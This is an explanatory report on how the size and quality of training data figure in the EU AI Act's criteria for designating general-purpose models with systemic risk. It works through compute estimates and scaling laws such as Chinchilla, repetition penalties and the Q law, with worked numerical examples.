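# Training data size and quality as drivers of AI capability and sources of systemic risk

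## What the AI Act says about training data

Training data is the material from which an AI model learns. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text, including web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and, increasingly, text generated by other models. The amount and quality of training data affect both what a model can do and the harm it can cause, since a model may learn dangerous knowledge, falsehoods or prejudices from its data.

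The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to decide that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra legal duties for the company that provides it. The Commission must consider seven criteria when making that decision, including the quality or size of the model's data set. The Act gives almost no guidance on how to judge either. How much weight the criterion deserves depends on how far data determines a model's capabilities, how data increases or reduces risk, and whether anyone can measure data quality well enough for a regulator to rely on the result.

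### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

Developers train a large model in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text or other data from a very large collection called the pretraining data set. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training software compares this prediction with the actual next token. This is called self-supervision, because the text already contains the correct answers and nobody has to label it. Data sets could grow so large because almost any text can be used this way, though not all text is equally useful.

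Training changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A small language model has a few billion parameters, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more. After each batch of text, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so it falls as the model improves. It is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in a hundred would have a loss of 4.6.

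Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For ordinary language models a simple rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four. The rule leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N must be the number in use, not the total.

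The guidelines on general-purpose models from the European Commission (2025) have an annex on training compute, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces some of the Commission's examples. "Model A" has 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

That figure comes from the Commission. Microsoft published the same two inputs for Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024. It credited the model's performance to heavily filtered web text and synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models.

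An estimate of training compute can also start from the hardware, which requires no knowledge of the training data. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines compute as a stand-in for capability. Its abstract describes parameter-based and hardware-based estimates, and states that complex model designs make estimation harder. In one of the Commission's own examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, roughly half its peak speed.

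Training compute (C) already reflects data size, so anyone who knows a model's compute and parameter count can calculate the number of training tokens (D). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* accordingly treats compute as a combined measure of model size and data set size. The formula does not include data quality, so training a given model on a trillion tokens of textbooks takes the same compute as training it on a trillion tokens of spam. It also does not distinguish repeated tokens from new ones. A model that goes through one trillion unique tokens four times has the same D as a model that goes through four trillion once.

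### Article 51: presumption and designation

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition includes models trained "with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale", but does not require this kind of training. A general-purpose model can fall into the stricter class of models with systemic risk in two ways.

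One way a model can be classified as posing systemic risk is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Since these are hard to establish directly, the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless its provider shows otherwise. A model with 100 billion parameters would pass this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Model A's training compute was about 1/130 of the threshold. According to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, a provider whose model meets the threshold has two weeks to notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The provider may argue under Article 52 that its model is an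 exception.

Under *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the computation counted towards the threshold includes that used for pretraining, fine-tuning (later training on smaller, more specific data) and generating synthetic data. If a provider improves its data by having another model write some of it, that computation counts, whereas using human editors or licensing a good archive adds nothing to the total.

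The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the high-impact class. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Designation requires no minimum amount of compute and is meant for models that fall below the 10²⁵ threshold. Training data becomes relevant here because the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII.

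A provider with a model in the class has to address risks of large-scale harm, which in The Brussels Times' summary include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

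### The criteria in Annex XIII

The annex contains seven criteria. A law firm's copy of the legal text, Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, has them in this order:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the data, in these words: "the quality or size of the data set, for example measured through tokens";
- (c) training compute, in FLOP or indicated by such things as estimated cost, training time or energy consumption;
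- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text to text or text to image, the state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind, and specific types such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it has access to;
- (f) a high impact on the EU's internal market due to reach, which the law presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
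- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Not every website reproduces the exact wording of point (b), which refers to "quality or size". The copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu matches. INNOQ's *Criteria for Designation of High-Impact Capabilities / Codes of Practice* has "quality and size" under the heading "Legal Text", along with a remark about multimodal data and two criteria, on serious incidents and critical infrastructure, that do not exist in the Act. The difference matters because "or" allows the Commission to base this part of its assessment on quality alone or on size alone.

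The annex gives tokens as an example measure of "quality or size", which is odd because tokens measure only size. Perhaps the drafters meant the example for size and had none for quality, or perhaps they assumed that more data is, at least roughly, better data. An official who wants to rely on quality will find no unit, test or threshold for it in the annex. The most workable definition of data quality is how much a given amount of data improves a model for a stated purpose. A collection of legal judgments, for example, may be excellent data for a model that drafts contracts and nearly useless for one that writes software.

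Point (b) also does not specify which data set it covers. Recital 111 uses the term "training data set", and Article 3 defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which covers fine-tuning as well as pretraining. A few thousand carefully written examples from the last stage of training would therefore fall under the criterion too, although they would add very little to the token count.

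The annex also assigns no weights to its criteria, and the recital calls for an overall assessment. The European Commission has stated in guidance on AI agents that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools, both under point (e), can be decisive for designation. It is easy to imagine such a case, but one decided by point (b) would need an argument that the data shows something about the model that tests of the finished model do not.

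### Amendments up to December 2026

Neither Article 51 nor Annex XIII appears to have changed by December 2026. The only large revision of the Act so far is the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and adds new prohibitions, but does not amend Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII. The Commission's consolidated text of Article 51, current to 27 July 2026, shows no amendments.

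The Commission could change both provisions without a new law, by adopting delegated acts under Article 51(3) for the thresholds and Article 52(4) for the annex. A delegated act is a secondary rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Omnibus keeps these powers in place. In February 2026 the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but listed the systemic-risk criteria as "de-prioritised", according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), published by the news service MLex, reported that two months later the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, though experts and EU governments had urged one. The article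 estimated that tens of models might soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

The designation process, at least, is now operating. The Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026, and the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records discussions on 23 November about evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. It does not mention a new threshold or new criteria.

### Data as a predictor and data as a hazard

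The Act does not state why data is on the list. One possible reason is that data helps predict capability. Large or good data sets tend to produce capable models, and capable models pose systemic risk, so an official who is unsure about a model's capabilities can learn something about them from its data. Another possible reason is that data can itself be a hazard, because a data set full of dangerous or defective material makes a model dangerous even if its general abilities are ordinary.

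The legal text fairly clearly favours reading training data as a predictor of capability. Recital 111 takes as its premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and Article 3 is consistent with Recital 111. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the opening line of Annex XIII, all seven criteria serve to determine whether a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to the high-impact class. The order of the list also fits this reading, since data comes between parameters and compute, the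 other two terms in C ≈ 6ND.

Still, there is some basis for reading the Act as treating training data as a hazard. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale as examples of systemic risk. Discrimination and disinformation are obviously connected to a model's training data. Elsewhere, the Act plainly treats bad data as a danger. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to train them on data sets that meet quality criteria, partly to find and correct biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. The Omnibus bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, and its explanation of the ban lists data cleaning first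 among the possible safeguards. However, these rules address other matters, and Annex XIII does not refer to them.

Whether data counts as a predictor in Annex XIII matters because good data would then be a warning sign of systemic risk, whereas Article 10 treats it as a way to reduce risk.

Suppose a company trains a small model on excellent data, with compute far below 10²⁵ FLOP. On the predictor reading, the data is a reason to look closer, because the model may be more capable than its compute suggests. The Commission would then turn to the benchmarks, and could designate the model if it matched the most advanced ones. That standard is demanding and rises over time, so a small model that equals the best of two years ago does not meet it. The Commission's guidelines also presume a model to be general-purpose only above 10²³ FLOP, as Mondaq notes, and Model A falls just short of that. On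 the hazard reading, the same excellent data counts in the model's favour, and the Commission has little reason to look at it. The exception is data that is excellent for a bad purpose, such as a superb collection of papers on making viruses more transmissible, which would be a cause for concern on both readings.

A large model may be trained on poor data, such as web pages full of duplicates, spam and errors. If its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the presumption applies regardless of data quality, although the provider might cite the poor data in arguing that its model is an exception. Below the threshold, the two criteria in point (b) conflict if they are read as predictors of capability. The size of the data set suggests a capable model, its quality suggests a weaker one, and the annex does not specify which should count for more.

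On the hazard reading, the poor data is itself the worry, because a widely used model could repeat falsehoods or discriminate against people on a very large scale. This worry is hard to fit into the Act because errors by a mediocre model are not a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities. The Commission would have to argue from impact instead, and it has some room to do so. Recital 111 allows for models with a significant effect on the internal market due to their reach, and the Commission has accepted that models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risk through reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in many steps). But the evidence for reach under points (f) and (g) is the number of users. The data would help to explain how bad the harm could be, which is a smaller role than the hazard reading gives it.

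The predictor reading therefore describes the law better, but it is a less complete account of how models go wrong, since experiments have shown that certain data can make a model dangerous without making it more capable. The readings also overlap, because the content of a data set helps determine which capabilities a model acquires, and a trillion tokens of fiction have the same token count as a trillion tokens of genetic sequences.

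### "Source of systemic risk" in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice uses the phrase "source of systemic risk" more narrowly, and does not list training data as one. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Appendix 1.3 of its safety and security chapter lists these sources: capabilities, such as skill in offensive cyber operations; propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, such as acting against its users' intentions; and affordances, meaning what the model's surroundings make possible, such as access to tools.

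In the Code's terms, training data gives rise to sources of risk, so calling it a source is imprecise. This distinction is reasonable given the order of events. A collection of virology papers in a training set does no harm by itself. Harm becomes possible when a model has learned something from the papers that it can apply, which is a capability.

The Commission uses Annex XIII to decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Providers use the appendix to work out what could go wrong with a model already in that class, so the appendix does not settle how to read the annex. A provider that found its model discriminating against some group would record this as a propensity, even if it knew exactly which training documents had caused it.

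## Scaling laws: how data size and quality enter the equations

Scaling laws give the most precise estimates available of how much a given amount of data adds to a model, which matters if training data belongs in Annex XIII as a predictor of capability. A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, training tokens or training compute. Researchers find one by training many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, recording the loss of each, and fitting a curve to the results. Developers then extend the curve to plan a large model, which they can usually afford to train only once.

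### The Chinchilla equation

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, as in C ≈ 6ND. The other five letters are fitted constants. The equation is named after Chinchilla, a model larger than those used in the fit, which the team built to test it.

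E is the loss that would remain for a perfect model with unlimited data. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable. For example, thousands of words could follow "She opened the door and saw". The second term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent the patterns in the text. The third, B/D^β, is the extra loss from having seen too little text. These two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and α and β determine how quickly.

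The original constants contained an error, so the calculations below use the corrected ones from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research group Epoch AI. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With this β, doubling the data removes only 22% of the data term, whereas it would remove half if β were 1. Halving the term takes nearly seven times as much data.

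### A worked example

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the equation gives:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658

L ≈ 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

Doubling the tokens to 2.8 trillion changes only the last term:

L ≈ 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0583 ≈ 1.957

The loss falls by 0.017, or less than 1%, while training compute doubles from about 5.9 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.1%. Even unlimited data would lower the loss by only 0.075.

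Doubling the parameters instead of the tokens would also lower the loss by about 0.017. This is no coincidence, because Chinchilla's designers were trying to get the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer with a fixed C can only have more tokens by having fewer parameters. The best split is the one where a 1% increase in either would reduce the loss by the same amount:

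αA/N^α = βB/D^β

For Chinchilla the left side is 0.0283 and the right side 0.0275, so the model is close to the optimum. Because α and β are nearly equal, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling when compute grows tenfold. Hoffmann and colleagues project that a model trained this way with almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act's threshold, would have 280 billion parameters and use 5.9 trillion tokens.

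Many developers instead train a smaller model on more data, because it is cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) mentions models with 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The number of tokens alone is therefore a poor guide. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses more than ten times as much text as Chinchilla and slightly more compute, yet the equation gives it a higher loss, 2.02. An official who knew only the token counts would rank the two models the wrong way round. With these constants, no amount of data would bring the smaller model level with Chinchilla, because its parameter term alone, 0.173, is larger than Chinchilla's parameter and data terms combined. That conclusion extends the curve far beyond the training runs it was fitted to, and it assumes text of the same quality.

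### From Kaplan to the newer equations

The idea that developers should devote much of their compute to training on more data is fairly recent. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), led by researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, established that loss falls smoothly as model size, data size and compute increase, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to train very large models on a relatively modest amount of data. Given ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers trained GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

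Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which determines how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it during training. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model, however long it trained, so the losses recorded partway through were higher than a short run would reach with a schedule matched to its length. Kaplan's models were also smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

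DeepMind tested its equation by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. It trained both models on the same collection of text, in slightly different proportions. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. The result is persuasive, although the team had only these two runs at large scale and had also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters.

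The constants turned out to be less reliable than the general advice. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They found that the original constants fitted these runs poorly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, though Chinchilla itself had 20. DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to inflate the data term by about 13% for a typical data set. With the rounded constants, doubling Chinchilla's data lowers the loss by 0.029, not 0.017. The corrected fit supports 20 tokens per parameter, but the uncertainty is still large: B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. DeepMind had also used a second method, which fits parabolas to the losses of models trained with equal compute, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* examines systematic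 biases in that one. (*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) also covers what such errors cost when developers scale up.)

Researchers have more recently questioned the form of the equation as well as its constants. The Chinchilla equation adds separate terms for parameters and data, so it predicts that going from 1.4 to 2.8 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.017 whether the model has 1 billion parameters or 1 trillion. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested that assumption with five model sizes and between 100 million and 400 million unique tokens. They found that the penalty for having less data grew with model size. Their proposed equation, SoftQ, includes an interaction between model size and data, and it predicted held-out runs better than the Chinchilla equation did.

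Other teams have reached similar conclusions. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla equation fits poorly at extreme values of N and D, and considers adding a term that contains both. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with the interaction in Kaplan's original equation. On one set of training runs, this cut the error in extrapolating to larger data sets from 1.98 to 0.88, but the error for the most distant predictions fell only from 2.46 to 2.32. The Chinchilla equation remains a good first approximation, but it is least dependable far outside the range of its data, where a regulator assessing the largest models would need it.

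### What repeated tokens are worth

The Chinchilla equation also assumes that every token is new. All of DeepMind's runs stopped before completing one full pass through the data set, called an epoch. According to Kim and colleagues, the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, so repeating data is becoming harder to avoid.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models on limited amounts of text, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. In place of D they put an effective amount of data, D′:

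D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first epoch. R* is a fitted constant, about 15, that determines how quickly repeats lose their value. With 1 trillion unique tokens, four epochs (R = 3) give a D′ of about 3.7 trillion, so the model gains almost as much as it would from 4 trillion new tokens. Sixteen epochs give about 10.5 trillion, and further epochs can never raise D′ above 16 trillion. In a direct comparison that supports the early part of this curve, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion tokens.

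In this formula, repeats can become worthless but never harmful. Real models can overfit, meaning that they memorise their training text and get worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen but expected better training settings to prevent it, so they left it out. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put it back in by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla equation:

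L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

Here D counts all tokens seen, including repeats, and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token, since larger models can memorise a small data set more easily.

They then tested the model size and number of epochs that each equation gives, using a more flexible version of their own equation. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla equation gave a model with 700 million parameters trained for 10 epochs, Muennighoff's formula gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, and the new equation gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs. The third model had the lowest perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), at 17.7 compared with 20.4 and 19.3 for the first two. This result contradicts Muennighoff's recommendation to favour smaller models and more epochs.

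In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) estimated the value of repeated tokens by looking up how much new text a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss, rather than by relying on a fitted formula. Tokens in a second epoch were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new token. The average value of repeats fell to one half after four or five epochs for models with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten for models with 300. Muennighoff's formula would still put that average at 0.88 after five epochs. The two studies used different training methods, and Chai and Xiong's main experiments stopped at 361 million parameters, so it is unclear which figure suits a frontier model better. In both studies, repeated tokens lost little value over the first few epochs.

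In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, the final loss was higher than after the single pass. The order of the data also affected the loss, which rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte when a model went over one portion several times before moving on to the next, even though the parameters, unique tokens and tokens seen were the same. For tokens that average four bytes, this is about 1.3 on the scale of the worked example, many times the effect of doubling Chinchilla's data. A provider that reported only its unique tokens and tokens seen would therefore leave out the order of the data, which affects how much the model learns.

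Better training methods can also get more out of a fixed data set. Kim and colleagues, at Stanford University, trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it overfitted. They corrected this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that continually pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The best value was about 30 times the usual one. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the two techniques combined, in the limit of infinitely many infinitely large models. Much of the benefit is still available in practice. When they trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate a group of eight, it kept 83% of the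 improvement from averaging.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes between cases where a model is limited by compute, by data or by its size. This distinction helps in interpreting token counts, because another trillion unique tokens could considerably help a developer with spare compute and a large model but make little difference to one whose model is too small to benefit.

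### A number for quality: the Q law

None of these equations has a term for data quality, so each new data set needs its own constants. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, tried to fix this by adding a single number for data quality, Q, to the Chinchilla equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Q ranges from just above 0 to 1, which stands for perfectly clean data. As Q falls, the data term grows at a rate that depends on γ. The University of Chicago researchers offer two definitions of Q. The simpler one is 1 minus the corrupted share of the data. The other is e^(−Δ), where Δ is a "deficiency" score that can combine noise, narrow coverage, repetition and synthetic text.

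Their experiments used the simpler definition. They trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of C4, a public collection of web text. To lower the quality, they replaced half the tokens in some of the documents with random ones. Damaging 25% of the documents in this way gave a Q of 0.75. At the lowest Q, 0.5, half the documents were damaged, and therefore about a quarter of all tokens. They tested each combination of seven Q levels and three data sizes three times, for a total of 63 runs. They did another 63 runs with a model that translates English into German, using blank tokens instead of random ones.

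For the language model, the fit gave β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401. For translation it gave β = 0.250 and γ = 0.173. Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models are robust to moderate corruption, because both values of γ are well below the 1 or 2 that statistical theory would suggest. This conclusion compares two different exponents. The theoretical ones describe how fast the effective amount of data shrinks, whereas γ describes how fast the loss term grows. To convert one to the other, find the amount of clean data, D_eff, that would give the same loss:

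D_eff^β = D^β × Q^γ, so D_eff = D × Q^(γ/β)

The exponent γ/β is 1.01 for the language model and 0.69 for translation. For language modelling, the effective amount of data therefore falls almost exactly in proportion to Q. Halving Q has about the same effect as discarding half the data, and a developer would need 2.02 times as many tokens to compensate. For translation, the factor is 1.62. Offsetting a drop in Q from 1 to 0.9 would take 11% more data for the language model and 8% more for the translation model. The translation model seems to tolerate some noise, but the language model gains nothing, on balance, from the damaged documents, even though half of their tokens are intact.

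The individual results suggest that even this is too optimistic at larger scales. The table compares the language model's average losses with the rise the fitted equation gives.

| Training tokens | Loss at Q = 1 | Loss at Q = 0.5 | Measured rise | Rise from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

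At 10 billion tokens, the measured damage is almost twice what the law predicts. By rough interpolation between the clean runs, 3.5 to 4.5 billion clean tokens would have done as well as 10 billion at Q = 0.5. The noisy data set contained about 5 billion tokens in undamaged documents, so adding the damaged half may have made the model worse than training on the undamaged half alone. This reading is tentative because there were only three data sizes, but it is worrying for anyone who wants to apply the law to data sets a thousand times larger.

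The experiments provide less evidence about how far quality can replace model size. Subramanyam and colleagues state that better data can make up for a smaller model, but they never varied the number of parameters within a task, so they could not estimate A and α. A rough estimate is possible using constants from the corrected Chinchilla equation. If halving Q halves Chinchilla's effective data, as it does in the language-model fit, the loss rises by about 0.022. Making up for that would take 2.5 times as many parameters, or about 173 billion. Alternatively, a 35-billion-parameter model with clean data would match the 70-billion-parameter one with noisy data. These numbers combine two unrelated experiments and show only the order of magnitude. If the estimate is about right, a large difference in quality can matter as much as a doubling of model size.

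### Why the best data depends on compute

Under the Q law, a cleaner data set always beats a dirtier one of the same size. But developers usually improve a data set by filtering it, which also makes it smaller. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million image–caption pairs from the web and applied a popular filter that keeps the 10% whose images and captions match most closely.

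When training covered 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filter improved average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5%. Beyond about 450 million, the unfiltered collection gave better results. By that point, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each pair around 35 times and had little left to learn from it, while a model trained on the unfiltered data had seen each pair only three or four times. The strictest filter setting was best for the shortest training and worst for the longest.

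Goyal and colleagues predict such reversals by describing a model's error after n samples as a × n^b + d, where a and d are positive and b is negative. A more negative b means more useful data. They assume that b shrinks by half after a certain number of repeats, so good data starts out very useful but quickly becomes less so when there is little of it. They fit these values separately for each quality group and combine them to estimate how a mixture would perform. They caution that the reversal might come much later in a pool ten times larger.

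The two laws are compatible. The Chicago team compared data sets of equal size over a single epoch, a setting in which cleaning has no downside. When cleaning reduces the amount of data, which data set is better depends on the planned length of training. A claim that a data set is high quality is therefore incomplete without both a purpose and a compute budget.

Language models show a similar pattern. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study, scored web documents with two automatic quality classifiers and sorted them into six groups. It fitted an equation covering model size, tokens, quality and repetition to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The equation predicted the losses of models with up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. With 500 billion tokens available, the best recipe for a 1.2-billion-parameter model training on 300 billion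 tokens took 76% of its training tokens from the top 5% of documents. For a 7-billion-parameter model training on 1 trillion tokens, that share fell to 40% because the larger run needed more variety.

Different recipes produce very similar losses, so even a prediction error of 0.15% can matter when comparing them. When Liu and colleagues tried 25 new recipes on one model size, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.76, which is high enough to discard bad recipes but not always to pick the best. The equation also assumes that documents with higher classifier scores contain more information, so it cannot show whether this is true. Testing that requires experiments that train models on the output of different filters.

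### What the fitted equations leave out

All these equations predict loss or something close to it, but the AI Act is concerned with capabilities. The two are only loosely related, because loss averages over every token and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. With the corrected constants, the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is only 0.026, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU. A fall of 0.017 from doubling the data may therefore matter more than it appears. The improvement was also uneven. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

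A model with lower loss sometimes performs worse. When Lovelace and colleagues tested this, the model built on Muennighoff's advice had a lower perplexity than the one built on Chinchilla's, 19.3 against 20.4, but did slightly worse on average across 19 language tasks. The differences were small, and the model built on their own recommendation did better than both on both measures. Loss could be a worse guide to dangerous capabilities, because a few thousand documents on a hazardous subject would hardly affect the average loss on web text.

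Loss is also a poor guide to harmful behaviour, and the equations have no term for what a model might do with its knowledge. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages with Chinchilla and compared their toxicity with that of Gopher's output. The average scores were practically the same (0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher), even though Chinchilla was clearly the better model.

The constants are also specific to a data set and training method. Besiroglu and colleagues mention research by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which better data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter, so the rule of 20 depends on data quality. Changing the learning rate in the Q experiments could move γ from 0.39 to 0.18 or 0.04, although it was stable at the settings a developer would normally choose. When Subramanyam and colleagues tested their language models on text from a different source,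 γ fell from 0.40 to 0.34. Losses from different data sets are not directly comparable. A model trained and tested on repetitive spam could have a very low loss because spam is easy to predict.

Random tokens are an unusual kind of bad data. They suit an experiment because they are easy to produce in exact amounts, and Subramanyam and colleagues confirmed that adding more of them moves a text steadily further from its original meaning. But much bad web text contains no random tokens. A fluent article full of false medical advice would count as perfectly clean under the simpler definition of Q, and so would racist essays, advertising copy and code with security flaws. For real data, the researchers suggest picking several measurable defects, weighting each by its importance or the results of preliminary tests, and converting the total into Q. Two assessors who chose different weights would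 then get different values of Q for the same data set.

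## Controlled experiments on which training text makes models more capable

Researchers can compare two data sets without first agreeing on how to score their quality. They train one model on each, keeping the architecture, number of parameters, number of training tokens, training compute and everything else the same, and then test both models. Any difference in the test scores therefore comes from the data or from chance. These experiments also measure what a model can do, whereas the scaling laws mostly predict loss.

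The method became standard in 2024. Before then, Li, Fang and colleagues pointed out in *DataComp-LM* (2024), researchers often compared models that differed in design and compute as well as data, which made it hard to tell what had caused an improvement. DataComp-LM is a contest in which only the data varies. Participants select documents from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then use a fixed recipe to train a model at one of five scales, from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens. The main score, CORE, averages 22 tests after rescaling each so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 100. On a test with four options per question, 40% correct becomes a score of 20.

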